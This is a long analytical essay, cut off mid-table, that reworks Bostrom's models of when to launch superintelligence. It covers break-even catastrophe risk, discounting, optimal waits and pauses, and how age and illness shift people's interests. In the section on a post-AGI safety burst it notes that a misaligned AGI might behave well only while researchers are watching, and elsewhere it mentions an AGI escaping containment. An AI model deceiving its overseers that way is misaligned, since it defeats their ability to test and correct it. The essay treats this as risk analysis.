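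Discounting lowers the break-even risk more than any other adjustment. Diminishing value of extra years alone would lower it only from 97% to 93%, because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40 that even a heavily reduced gain is large.

A curvature of 0.26 also seems too mild to describe most people. Someone with that curvature would refuse the coin flip but accept a 39% chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling their remaining life. The estimate comes from ordinary health economics studies, so applying it to lives of many centuries is a big extrapolation.

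People seem far more cautious when asked directly. In an informal poll that thezvi cites, a majority would not accept even a 1% risk, although thezvi suspects they would accept somewhat more if they really had to choose. Haggstrom likewise guesses that an average person would not say that living to 1,000 was worth even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe.

With the same discount rate and quality weight, the model gives a break-even risk of 1% only if the curvature is about 0.99, far above any value in the studies Bostrom relies on. More likely, people are counting things the model leaves out, such as their children's future or the survival of humanity. A poll of one blogger's readers is weak evidence about the world's population, but the gap between 1% and 61% is too large to be explained entirely by who answered.

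### Uncertain and delayed treatment

All of these figures assume that a successful launch ends aging for everyone on the same day. The earlier estimates were much less favorable, with a treatment lag of 5 to 40 years and about a 20% chance that no cure ever comes. The model can include both. After a launch that goes well, suppose people keep dying at the old rate until the treatment arrives, and continue to do so if it never does. Then:

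**value after a safe launch = A + c × s × (B − A)**

Here A is the value of an ordinary remaining life, B is the value of a life without aging, and c is the chance of a cure. The factor s = e^(−(hazard + discount rate) × lag) is the chance of living until the cure arrives, discounted for the years of waiting.

This example assumes a 50% chance of a cure after 10 years, no discounting and no change in quality of life. With a 2.5% annual risk of death, 78% of people live for another 10 years. Each person therefore has a 39% chance (half of 78%) of living to receive a cure that adds 1,360 years, which is an average gain of about 530 years. Adding the 40 years expected without a cure gives 570, so the break-even risk is 1 − 40 ÷ 570, or 93%.

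With a 3% discount rate, getting the cure immediately adds only 14.4 discounted years (32.6 − 18.2). The 10-year wait reduces this gain to 58% of its value, and the 50% chance of a cure halves what remains, leaving 4.1 years. The expected total is 22.3 years instead of 18.2, so the break-even risk is just 19%.

The next table gives the results for other cases. These are new calculations that use Bostrom's hazards, and he does not report them himself.

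| Chance of a cure | Treatment lag | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 97% | 44% |
| 80% | 5 years | 96% | 32% |
| 80% | 15 years | 95% | 22% |
| 50% | 10 years | 93% | 19% |
| 80% | 40 years | 91% | 7% |
| 10% | 20 years | 67% | 3% |

Without discounting, uncertainty and delay make little difference. A 10% chance of a cure in 20 years triples average life expectancy, from 40 years to 122, because the few people who benefit gain so much. With discounting, the same prospect adds only about half a year to a discounted life expectancy of 18.2 years, so it would justify hardly any risk of catastrophe.

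The row with an 80% chance and a 15-year lag uses the middle estimates from the earlier discussion of treatments. It gives 95% without discounting and 22% with a 3% discount rate. Two people who agree on the biology and put the catastrophe risk at 50% would therefore reach opposite conclusions if one discounts at 3% and the other does not discount.

The discounted results do not depend much on the unrealistic assumption of a constant hazard. With remaining lifetimes spread evenly between 0 and 80 years, the 19% becomes 17%, and the 3% stays about the same. They depend more on quality of life. If life became twice as good once the cure arrived, the 19% would rise to 43% and the 3% to 8%.

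The probability of a cure can also represent the share of people who get it. A LessWrong commenter asked why Bostrom assumes that everyone would get the longer life, and suggested that perhaps only billionaires would. In a model that uses only averages, a guaranteed cure for one person in ten is worth as much as a 10% chance of a cure for everyone. The last row of the table therefore also describes a treatment that arrives in 20 years and reaches a tenth of the population.

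Another commenter objected that the paper never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. This could matter a great deal, since the 40-year life expectancy used for a world without superintelligence leaves out this possibility. Suppose ordinary research has a 30% chance of ending aging in 40 years, while superintelligence would have an 80% chance of doing so in 15. Without discounting, life expectancy without superintelligence rises from 40 years to 190, and the break-even risk falls from 95% to 76%. At a 3% discount rate, the break-even risk falls only from 22% to 20%, because a cure 40 years away is worth little today.

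The version of the paper on Bostrom's website says it "becomes clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the version on LessWrong says it "becomes plausible". The LessWrong wording is better because the claim depends on a cure that may come late or never.

### The objection from killing 97% of people

In a footnote, Bostrom adds that catastrophe risk could also stand for the fraction of humanity that a launch would kill on average. He points out that an AI whose goals conflict with ours might not kill everyone, so he thinks the highest tolerable chance of launching such an AI could be above 97%, and plausibly as high as 100%.

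This assumes that the survivors of a bad launch would get the full benefits of a good one. Suppose a badly aligned AI would kill half of humanity. With a 3% discount rate, the highest tolerable chance of launching one would be 88% if the survivors still got 1,400-year lives. It would be 61% if they got only ordinary lives, and lower if the AI made their lives miserable.

A LessWrong commenter drew a more troubling conclusion from the same footnote. If only the average fraction of deaths matters, then a 97% chance of killing everyone is no worse than certainly killing 97% of people. Suppose someone could give 3% of humanity 1,400 more years of life by killing everyone else today. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42 (3% of 1,400), so this would count as an improvement under the launch-now-or-never model. The commenter expected nearly everyone to find it horrifying.

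The commenter argued that Bostrom's gamble is, if anything, the worse of the two for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the surviving 3% could have children and rebuild, while a failed launch would leave nobody. Choosing the survivors by lottery would make the killing fairer, and choosing whole groups of families and friends would avoid separating them, but neither change would make it acceptable.

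Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is "acceptable". The model ignores how years of life are distributed among people and whether extra years lose value. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes are equally good or bad. Such a lottery would also give people equal chances but very unequal lives, and some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

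He is right about what the calculation can prove. But the paper encourages the stronger reading. It labels its table of break-even risks "Acceptable AI-risk", and its abstract says that even high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting".

Adding diminishing value to the model does not answer the objection either, because it only changes the break-even risk. If a lottery decides who dies, each person faces the same odds in the mass killing as in the risky launch, so any formula based only on each person's own prospects gives the two the same value. With a break-even risk of 61%, killing up to 61% of people to benefit the rest would be worthwhile under the model. The commenter made the same point about all of the paper's more complicated models.

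The remaining considerations are unequal outcomes and the difference between killing people and allowing a technology to develop. Oddly, the concern about unequal outcomes counts in favor of the gamble, but only because a failed launch would kill everyone and so treat them equally. The distinction between killing and allowing is more convincing for bystanders than for the people who would launch the AI. If they launched it believing it had a 61% chance of killing everyone, they could hardly say they had only allowed technology to progress.

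## How long to wait for safer AI

The launch-now-or-never model leaves out the option of waiting for safety research to make AI less dangerous. More people would die from ordinary causes during the wait.

### When another year stops being worth it

Bostrom cites a minimalist model of this trade-off that Binder published in 2021. Until humanity launches superintelligence, it faces a constant yearly chance of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases. The launch then either ends that danger for good or kills everyone. The only goal is to get through both dangers:

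**chance of success = chance of surviving until the launch × (1 − catastrophe risk at launch)**

Waiting lowers humanity's chance of surviving until the launch and raises the chance that the launch is safe. The product of these two chances is highest when the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe launch equals the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Suppose a year's wait lowers the risk of catastrophe at launch from 20% to 18%. The chance of a safe launch then rises from 80% to 82%, a relative increase of 2.5%, so the wait is worthwhile if the risk of extinction from other causes that year is below about 2.5%.

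If catastrophe risk falls by 10% of its value each year and the background danger is 0.1% a year, humanity should wait until catastrophe risk is down to about 1%. A government that put the chance of its own destruction at 1% a year would do best to launch at about 9%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 5% could therefore lead such a government to launch, even though humanity as a whole would be better off waiting until it fell to about 1%.

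Bostrom's waiting model is almost the same, except that the background danger is each person's own death. He sets this risk at 2.5% a year, as in the launch-now-or-never model. If the catastrophe risk falls by 10% a year, that change alone raises the level at which launching beats waiting from about 1% to about 19%.

### The waiting formula

The best number of years to wait is

**t\* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]**

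where

- p₀ is the catastrophe risk if the launch happened today
- m₀ is the mortality hazard before the launch, 0.025 a year
- m₁ is the mortality hazard after a successful launch, 0.000714 a year (a life expectancy of 1,400 years)
- r is the rate of safety progress in continuous form. If risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so 10% a year gives r = 0.105
- ln is the natural logarithm.

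If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once.

If the risk is 20% today and safety progress is 10% a year, the expression in brackets is 0.2 × 0.1304 ÷ 0.0243, or 1.074. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives a wait of 0.67 years, or about 8 months. If the risk is 50% today, the expression is 2.68 and the wait is 9.4 years. At Bostrom's hazard, 21% of people would die during that wait, but the average person's chance of being alive after the launch would rise from 50% to 64%, and average remaining life would rise from 700 years to about 910.

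The formula comes from asking what one more year of waiting would do when the risk is p. Catastrophe risk falls by about r × p. Against that, a person has a chance m₀ of dying during the year, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is m₀ × (1 − p). The person also gets to live the year itself, which is worth 1/1,400 of what a successful launch would bring, or m₁. The gains equal the loss when r × p + m₁ = m₀ × (1 − p), and solving for p gives the *launch-now threshold*:

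**launch-now threshold = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)**

It is better to wait if the risk is above this threshold and to launch if it is below. The wait lasts until safety research brings the risk down from p₀ to the threshold. The threshold is about 69% when safety progress is 1% a year, 19% at 10% and 3% at 50%.

One can also write it in terms of the break-even risk:

**launch-now threshold = break-even risk × m₀ ÷ (m₀ + r)**

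The break-even risk of 97% affects this threshold only as a multiplier close to 1. At 10% progress, the other factor is 0.19, and the threshold depends almost entirely on it. Even if success brought an endless life of unimaginable quality, the threshold would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. So a person who accepts the 97% figure and thinks the risk today is 50% should still oppose launching today if safety research is making reasonable progress.

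To include a discount rate, one adds it to m₀ in both places in the last fraction. A discount rate of 3% a year lowers the threshold to 37% when progress is 1% and to 15% when progress is 10%, but leaves it at about 3% when progress is 50%.

The formula assumes that aging ends on the day of the launch. With the earlier middle estimates (an 80% chance of a cure and a treatment lag of 15 years), the threshold at 10% progress is still 18% without discounting, but it falls to about 7% at a 3% discount rate. At that rate, these estimates lengthen the best wait from 2.6 years to 9.4 for a starting risk of 20%. Bostrom does not report this case, but it matters for anyone who discounts, because a slow cure gives them much less reason to hurry.

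### Why slow and fast progress both favor short waits

These are some of Bostrom's results. The first figure in each cell is without discounting and the second is with a 3% discount rate.

| Safety progress per year | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now / now | Now / never | Now / never |
| 1% | Now / now | Now / 29 years | 14 years / 76 years |
| 10% | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 years / 11.3 years | 13.8 years / 15.8 years |
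| 50% | 2.6 years / 2.6 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years | 4.6 years / 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years / 1.3 years | 1.7 years / 1.7 years | 1.9 years / 1.9 years |

The best wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls, and if it is very fast, a short wait removes most of the danger, so waiting longer gains little. Without discounting, a person who puts the risk at 50% today should launch at once if progress is below about 2.3% a year. Above that rate, the best wait rises to a peak of about 9.6 years when progress is 7% or 8% a year, then falls.

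"Now" therefore has two meanings in the table. It can mean that the AI is safe enough, but at a 20% risk and 1% progress, or a 50% risk and no progress, it means that waiting would not help and that a long life after the gamble is worth more than an ordinary life without it. Discounting lowers the value of that long life, which is why it turns "now" into "never" at a 50% risk but hardly affects the rows with fast progress.

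The longest optimal waits in the model would outlast everyone now alive. At 0.1% progress, a 95% risk and a 3% discount rate, the optimal launch date is 784 years away. With a constant hazard of death of 2.5% a year, about 25 of today's 8.3 billion people would still be alive by then, and with real death rates there would be none.

The LessWrong version of the paper misprints one of the undiscounted results. For 1% progress and a 95% risk, it lists a wait of 14.3 years, the same as for an 80% risk, but the formula gives 31.4 years. A commenter who recreated the model found the error, which does not affect the paper's conclusions.

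More importantly, the same commenter found that the exact launch date has little effect on life expectancy. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 8 months, which gives an average remaining life of about 1,120 years and a 19% risk at launch. Waiting five years reduces life expectancy by just over 2% and lowers the risk to 12%. Waiting 11 years reduces life expectancy by 10%, to 1,008 years, and lowers the risk to about 6%. Anyone who gives even a little weight to something outside the model, such as the survival of humanity, could therefore justify waiting years longer. When the commenter accepted a 10% loss of life expectancy in every scenario, all the launch dates in the undiscounted results moved at least four years later, and many moved 10 to 20 years later.

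Bostrom's fuller model uses a 3% discount rate, assumes that life after the launch is twice as good, and gives extra years less weight. With safety progress of 10%, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 21%, whether today's risk is 50% or 99%. This threshold is about 4% with 50% progress and between 48% and 60% with 1% progress. The acceptable risk at launch therefore depends more on the rate of safety progress than on today's risk.

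Nobody has measured that rate. Measuring it would require knowing the catastrophe risk in at least two different years, and informed people's estimates for any single year differ by a factor of ten or more. The model also assumes that the rate never changes, so cutting the risk from 50% to 45% takes as long as cutting it from 2% to 1.8%. This is doubtful, since the easiest problems tend to get solved first. Bostrom drops the assumption in his next model.

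### A pause after AGI exists

Nobody can launch AGI today, so Bostrom splits the wait into the time until AGI exists and a deliberate pause before launching it. He thinks the pause is easier to choose, because technical difficulty and competition largely determine when AGI arrives, while a few company leaders or officials might decide what to do once they have it.

He also expects safety research to go much faster at that point. His assumed schedule is:

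| Time since AGI became available | Yearly fall in catastrophe risk |
|---|---|
| First 0.3 years (3.6 months) | 70% |
| Next year | 25% |
| Next 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| After that | 2% |

Under this schedule, the risk falls by 48% in the first 1.3 years. Over the next five years it falls by 5% a year, which removes less than a quarter of what is left.

The table gives the best pause when safety progress before AGI is 5% a year. The column headings show the risk of launching AGI today, so an AGI that arrives later is already safer than its heading indicates. The last column is a new calculation from Bostrom's rates.

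| AGI arrives in | Best pause, 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | Risk at launch if it is 50% today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 26% |
| 5 years | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 20% |
| 10 years | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 16% |
| 20 years | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 10% |

The same few pause lengths recur because the assumed rate of progress drops at 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years. Across Bostrom's eight scenarios and seven levels of risk, pausing is optimal in the model in 44 cases, and in 32 of them the pause ends exactly on one of those dates. The paper's finding that the best pause often lasts "months or a small number of years" therefore mostly reflects how long Bostrom assumed fast progress would last. If he had assumed four years, many of the pauses would have been about four years long.

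The model also allows for a more dangerous world during the pause, for instance because near-AGI systems help people make biological weapons. If AGI arrived today and the risk was 80%, doubling the mortality hazard to 5% a year would shorten the best pause from 6.3 years to 2.6. At a 50% risk, the best pause would stay at 1.3 years because the early gains in safety are so large. The model leaves out the chance that an AGI escapes or that someone steals it while its developers are studying it. But a 1.3-year pause that lowers the risk from 50% to 26% would be worthwhile even if keeping the system in a laboratory carried a risk of several percent a year.

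Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then take their time before launching it. The first half follows when the model allows the decision-maker to speed up AGI's arrival as well as choose the length of the pause. If AGI would otherwise come in ten years and the risk today is 50%, the best choice in the model is to build it immediately and launch it after 1.3 years.

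Hurrying raises the risk at launch to 26%, compared with 16% after ten more years of ordinary safety work. Only the second half of the slogan, then, describes a way to make the launch safer. In the model, the extra ten percentage points are worth accepting because launching sooner saves people who would die in the meantime and brings the better life forward.

### Is the burst of safety progress real?

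Bostrom gives an argument for the burst but no data to support the 70% and 25%. Before AGI exists, he says, researchers can study only its predecessors and have to guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can run the real system under controlled conditions, look for the ways it fails and use its abilities to speed up their work.

The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* partly agrees. It says automated safety research is very important because human researchers are too few and too slow. It also argues that even if AI did most or all of the work, the result would depend on how much time it had. That is a good reason to pause once such help is available, but we can't tell from it whether the risk would fall by 70% a year or by 10%.

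The burst may also be smaller, for two reasons. An AGI that is dangerous because its goals conflict with ours would be unreliable in helping to make itself safe, and it might behave well only while researchers were watching. And if AGI is only a modest improvement on the system before it, researchers will already have learned most of what they could learn from studying AGI itself, so a more gradual transition makes a sudden jump in safety less likely.

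If there is no burst and the risk starts at 50% today and falls by a steady 10% a year, Bostrom's fuller model puts the best launch date 8.4 years from now. It makes no difference how much of that time comes before AGI and how much after.

| AGI arrives in | Best pause with the burst | Best pause with steady 10% progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 4.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 5 years | 1.3 years | 3.4 years |
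| 10 years | 1.0 years | None |
| 20 years | 3.6 months | None |

"Swift to harbor, slow to berth" is good advice only if most of the safety comes from the final stage before launch. Without the burst, hurrying and pausing are no longer both worthwhile. If AGI is five years away, there is no reason to hurry, since the best launch date is later than that anyway, and the pause should be longer than Bostrom suggests. If AGI is 20 years away, hurrying would still help under this model, but no pause would be needed at the end.

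### Launching when the tests look good

In the models so far, the decision-maker knows the catastrophe risk exactly. In Bostrom's last model, the risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely, and safety tests give clues about which it is. Bostrom describes these as the risks when AGI arrives, but his results fit only if they are the risks of a launch today. The decision-maker cannot fix a launch date in advance and needs a rule for when to launch based on the test results.

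Developers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. A system's chance of failing a test equals its current risk, so it will almost certainly fail at 95% risk and pass at 5%. The tests are much worse at distinguishing similar risks. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80%, so a single pass hardly helps to tell them apart.

If AGI existed today, under the best rule a system that started with a true risk of 1% would be launched after an average of 1.4 years, and one that started at 99% after 8.9 years. By then the more dangerous system would still have roughly a 38% chance of killing everyone. Averaged over all seven possibilities, tests lower the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6% and lengthen the pause from 3.9 to about 5 years. If AGI arrives in 20 years and progress until then is 5% a year, tests shorten the average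 pause from 1.3 years to 11 months and barely change the risk.

These gains are small partly because the model assumes so few tests, only two in the first 1.3 years. Real developers could run thousands, although many tests that share a blind spot are together worth little more than one. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to stop after a bad result.

### How a real pause could fail

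The models assume that one person can set the launch date. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways an attempt to pause could go wrong. A pause might come too early and use up the public's patience before it was needed. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or into military programs if the rules exempt national security. Computer chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI would advance explosively once the pause ended. Governments might build an oppressive surveillance system to enforce the pause. A temporary pause might also turn into a permanent ban.

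A LessWrong commenter called most of the list straw men. The commenter argued that several items describe a failed pause, while a real one would also stop progress in chips and algorithms and last until there was agreement on safety. This fairly describes what advocates want, but anyone deciding whether to push for a pause also has to consider the chance that the actual pause would fall short of it.

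A rough calculation shows how high the required chance of success can be. Suppose the risk is 50%, and an attempted pause of 1.3 years either works as planned or backfires and raises the risk to 60%. With Bostrom's burst, a pause that works lowers the risk to 26%, so trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 34%. With steady progress of 5% a year, a pause that works lowers the risk only to 47%, and the chance of success would have to be above 88%. The 60% is invented, but in general, a pause that would lower the risk by less needs a higher chance of success to be worth trying.

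A delay could turn into a permanent ban, partly for psychological reasons. People may postpone the launch each time the date arrives, or the people in charge may always be healthy and middle-aged, with good personal reasons to wait another decade. The waiting formula itself does not lead to endless delay. If it gives a wait of 9.4 years now, it will give 8.4 years a year from now, because the risk will have fallen while the threshold stays the same. Endless delay would come from people not following the rule, or from safety progress stalling while the risk was still high.

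The risk that a pause will fail also depends on who imposes it. Bostrom most favors having the leading developer use some of its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. This needs no new laws, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. However, he puts the current lead at a few months, which might cover the first 3.6 months of his burst but not the 1.3 years that is most often optimal in his model. A longer pause would need either a government moratorium, which could last too long or push the work into the military, or an international agreement, which some countries might break. He thinks the United States and China could perhaps agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centers were idle.

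## What a year of delay costs, and to whom

A pause that governments agreed on could last for years, so it matters how many lives each year of delay would lose or save. About 62 million people die every year. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe and would end aging at once if it went well. It would then have an 80% chance of saving those 62 million people, so a year's delay would mean about 50 million more deaths on average. But in a population of 8.3 billion, each percentage point of catastrophe risk adds 83 million expected deaths. Waiting a year therefore saves lives on average if it lowers the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points (50 ÷ 83).

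### A rule for one more year

The same reasoning gives a rule that works for a single person as well as for the world. It is worth waiting another year if

**fall in catastrophe risk > mortality hazard × (1 − catastrophe risk)**

To see why, call the hazard h and the risk p. Someone who launches now has a 1 − p chance of surviving. Someone who waits a year has a (1 − h) × (1 − p + fall) chance of surviving both the year and the launch, where "fall" is the drop in p over that year. Multiplying this out, ignoring the tiny product of h and the fall, and comparing the result with 1 − p gives the rule.

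The last factor matters most when the risk is high. At a risk of 90%, a year's wait would be worthwhile for the average person if it lowered the risk by even 0.1 percentage points.

The rule assumes that the only goal is to be alive after the launch. This is a good approximation if success brings 1,400 years of life, because the year spent waiting is worth little in comparison. It is less accurate for people who discount the future, who have more reason to wait than the rule implies.

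### Real death rates and constant ones

A year of delay does much more harm in Bostrom's models because they use a constant annual death rate of 2.5% instead of the actual 0.75%. At a risk of 20%, a year's wait has to lower the risk by 2 percentage points to be worthwhile in his models, compared with 0.6 at the actual death rate.

The 2.5% annual death rate gives the right average of 40 remaining years only because implausibly long lives offset too many early deaths. At that rate, about 14% of everyone now alive, including today's pensioners, would still be alive in 80 years. This made no difference to the undiscounted choice between launching now and never, but the choice between launching now and in five years depends on how many people die in those five years.

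One can correct this without changing anything else in the model. Suppose the hazard for people now alive starts at 0.75% and rises by 3.7% of its value each year as they age, so that they still have 40 years left on average. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the undiscounted best wait that Bostrom reports, and the second is a new calculation of the best wait under this rising hazard.

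| Safety progress per year | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Now / now | Now / 8 years | 14 years / 25 years |
| 10% | 8 months / 8.4 years | 9.4 years / 15 years | 14 years / 18 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years / 4.1 years | 3.9 years / 5.4 years | 4.6 years / 6 years |

The biggest change is in the case with a 20% risk and 10% progress, where the wait grows from 8 months to more than 8 years. About 7% of people, or 590 million, would die during the longer wait. Even so, the average person's chance of being alive after the launch would be 85%, compared with 81% after a wait of 8 months, a difference of about 350 million people.

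The best wait of 8.4 years is a rough estimate. If the death rate stayed at 0.75% a year, the best wait would be about 11 years. If people's remaining lifetimes were spread evenly between 0 and 80 years, it would be about 6. A full calculation would need the number of people and the death rate at every age worldwide. It would probably give between 8 and 11 years, because the death rate will rise slowly at first while most people are still young.

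A treatment lag, by contrast, shortens the best wait before launch. If treatments take 15 years to arrive, delaying the launch by a year harms the people who would die in the sixteenth year, when today's population will be older and dying faster. It doesn't harm those who die this year, because they would have died before the treatments came. With a 15-year lag and an 80% chance of a cure, the best wait falls from 8.4 years to about 5. With a 3% discount rate and no lag, it is about 10 years, compared with 2.6 years in Bostrom's own discounted results.

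The correction also affects how long the pause after AGI arrives should last. Under Bostrom's schedule, a risk that starts at 50% falls to 26% after 1.3 years, then by 5% of its value a year. The next year of work therefore removes about 1.3 percentage points. With a hazard of 2.5%, a further year must remove 1.9 points to justify the delay, so the pause should end there. At the real death rate it must remove only 0.6, so the pause should continue for another five years, until the risk is falling by only 2% of its value a year. This calculation ignores discounting and any improvement in the quality of life. Bostrom's fuller model includes both, and they would make the extra time much shorter.

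Bostrom opens the LessWrong version of the paper by advising readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, which is a reasonable answer to a correction like this one. Some of his general conclusions still hold. Very fast safety progress still favors short waits, and at a 20% risk, very slow progress still favors launching at once. But his conclusion that the best delay is typically under ten years, unless the risk is very high and progress is slow, depends on the constant hazard. At a 50% risk and 10% progress, the realistic figure for the best delay is about 15 years.

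### The young, the old and the sick

An average hides most of the disagreement, because the death rate at 85 is about 45 times the rate at 30. The next table applies the rule to American men, using the Social Security Administration's death rates (the rate for 85 is estimated from those for 80 and 90). The waits are calculated assuming that safety progress is 10% a year and that success ends aging immediately.

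| Age | Chance of dying this year | Fall in risk that justifies a year's wait, at 20% risk | Best wait, 20% risk today | Best wait, 50% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.21% | 0.17 points | 17 years | 22 years |
| 50 | 0.51% | 0.41 points | 9 years | 14 years |
| 70 | 2.3% | 1.8 points | 9 months | 6 years |
| 85 | About 9.5% | 7.6 points | None | 5 months |

The 2.5% annual risk of death in Bostrom's models is that of an American man of about 71. The models therefore calculate how long to wait as if everyone on Earth were that old. The LessWrong user DaystarEld complained that the paper takes the standpoint of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family". The complaint was about other omissions, but the description also fits the death rate in the models fairly well.

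If waiting a year lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18%, only people whose chance of dying that year is above about 2.4% do better with an immediate launch. The world's median age is in the early thirties, so a large majority would gain from waiting. Death rates at a given age are higher in poor countries, so an immediate launch becomes the better option at a younger age there, but the difference is too small to change this conclusion.

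Serious illness has the same effect as old age. Anyone whose chance of dying this year is greater than the risk of catastrophe from launching now should want a launch today, even if another year of work would make the AI perfectly safe. If that risk is 20%, this applies to a 40-year-old with a cancer that kills a quarter of patients within a year. Waiting a year would give that patient a 75% chance of being alive after the launch, compared with 80% for launching now.

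The patient gains only if the cure comes almost immediately, however, and the same is true of the very old. Take an 85-year-old who has about six years left and discounts the future at 3%. This person has a 23% chance of living another 10 years. If a launch had an 80% chance of leading to treatments in that time, it would be worth a catastrophe risk of about 40% to them. If the treatments took 20 years, the chance of living to get them would be 0.4%, and the launch would be worth a risk of only about 1%. With a long lag, the oldest people would be risking the years they still have for almost no gain, and people now in their fifties and sixties would have the strongest reason to hurry.

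Young people who discount the future have a reason to wait even if AI never gets any safer. If the risk is 20% whenever AI is launched, a 30-year-old with a discount rate of 3% would get about 26 discounted years from a launch today and about 28.5 from a launch in 20 years. Waiting would let them live through two decades in which they were unlikely to die anyway before facing the risk. A healthy young patient would put off a dangerous operation for the same reason if its benefits came only in old age.

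Politicians' ages could therefore influence the decision. A leader of 80 is 11 times as likely to die within a year as one of 50. *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a LessWrong post about the paper, describes Western politics as "something of a gerontocracy" with an extra incentive to rush. According to the post, wider public debate about this will come once AI starts to produce very promising medical results. But the heads of AI companies are mostly much younger, so as far as their own survival goes, they have an interest in patience.

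### Priority to the worst off

When groups disagree like this, one can simply add up everyone's gains and losses. *Prioritarians* instead give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favors an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. The old and the sick also can't wait for better odds.

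Suppose 90% of people have an annual death rate of 0.3% and 10% have one of 4.8%, which gives the real average of 0.75%. If priority for the worst off makes the second group count double, the weighted average rises to 1.1%. At a risk of 20%, a year's wait then has to lower the risk by 0.9 points instead of 0.6 to be worthwhile. The second group would have to count almost nine times as much as everyone else to bring the average up to the constant 2.5% in Bostrom's models. Priority for the worst off therefore shortens the best wait, but moderate weights don't close the gap between real death rates and that constant rate.

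Bostrom thinks the argument also holds when poor countries are included. Their populations are younger, and the young gain from waiting, but he argues that their shorter lives outweigh this. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and the poorest countries. The gap in average *remaining* years is much smaller because people in poor countries are younger, but they still have fewer years left.

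It is less obvious that the old are worse off than the young, because they have fewer years ahead of them but have already had more. Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived weaken a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill both at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less, since without the drug both would die at the same age.

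He prefers to compare whole lifespans. In rich countries, he suggests, people now around 80 will have the shortest lives, because younger people will benefit from decades of further medical progress and centenarians have already outlived almost everyone. This again supports giving extra weight to the old, and so an earlier launch. In poor countries, where many children die, he thinks the answer is unclear.

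The main opposing view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", holds that dying before about 70 is bad for a person but that living much longer than 70 adds little. This would make the best launch date significantly later, because the long lives that AI might bring would lose most of their value, and a failed launch would mainly harm the young, who have not yet had their 70 years.

A strict version of the view allows only small risks. According to the US life tables, a 50-year-old has an 83% chance of reaching 70. If reaching 70 were all that mattered, even a perfect cure could add only 17 percentage points, so the break-even risk would be 17% instead of 97%. An 85-year-old would have nothing to gain or lose. These figures leave out improvements in quality of life, which Bostrom points out would still count.

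He thinks the full cup appeals to people because old age now brings illness, loneliness and the loss of abilities, and a treatment that restored youth would remove most of these. He also cites a 1998 study in which Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated how much the patients wanted to live, and a year later the surviving patients would give up even less.

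The study is good evidence that life doesn't lose its value at 70, but it weakens Bostrom's claim that the sick have less to lose. If very old hospital patients would hardly give up a month of life for perfect health, they evidently value the life they have almost as much as healthy people value theirs. Their case for haste then depends much more on how soon they will die than on how bad their lives are now.

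The "fair innings" view in bioethics, which Bostrom mentions in a footnote, is harder to answer. It says that everyone is entitled to a normal lifespan, and that people who would otherwise miss out on one should have priority. Because this is a claim about fairness, it doesn't depend on how pleasant a rejuvenated old age would be. On this view, a 30-year-old killed by a failed launch suffers a greater injustice than an 80-year-old who dies waiting for a safer one. Bostrom notes that the standard would change if it became normal to live to 500. After a successful launch, an 80-year-old who had just missed it would seem to have been treated very unfairly. But the normal lifespan today is still about 80 years, and people deciding whether to launch can't reasonably assume that the launch will succeed and change it.

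### Selfish and altruistic deadlines

So far we have assumed that people in each age group care only about themselves. Brad West's essay *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* compares such people with those who also care about future generations. West imagines a choice between activating AGI today, with a 50% risk of extinction, and waiting 70 years, when the risk will be 1%. For a selfish person of 55, activating it today might make sense, because it offers a 50% chance of living for millennia, while waiting offers at most a few more decades. An altruist would find it abhorrent, because it risks all future lives to benefit people alive now.

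The example exaggerates the conflict by leaving out the launch dates in between. If the risk falls from 50% to 1% over 70 years at a constant proportional rate, that rate is 5.4% a year. We can then work out when each person would want to launch. The last row of the table is for humanity as a whole and uses the background extinction rate of 0.1% a year that Binder gives as an example in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

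| Whose interest | Yearly danger at the start | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 80 | 5.6% | About a month | 50% |
| Man of 55 | 0.75% | 13 years | 25% |
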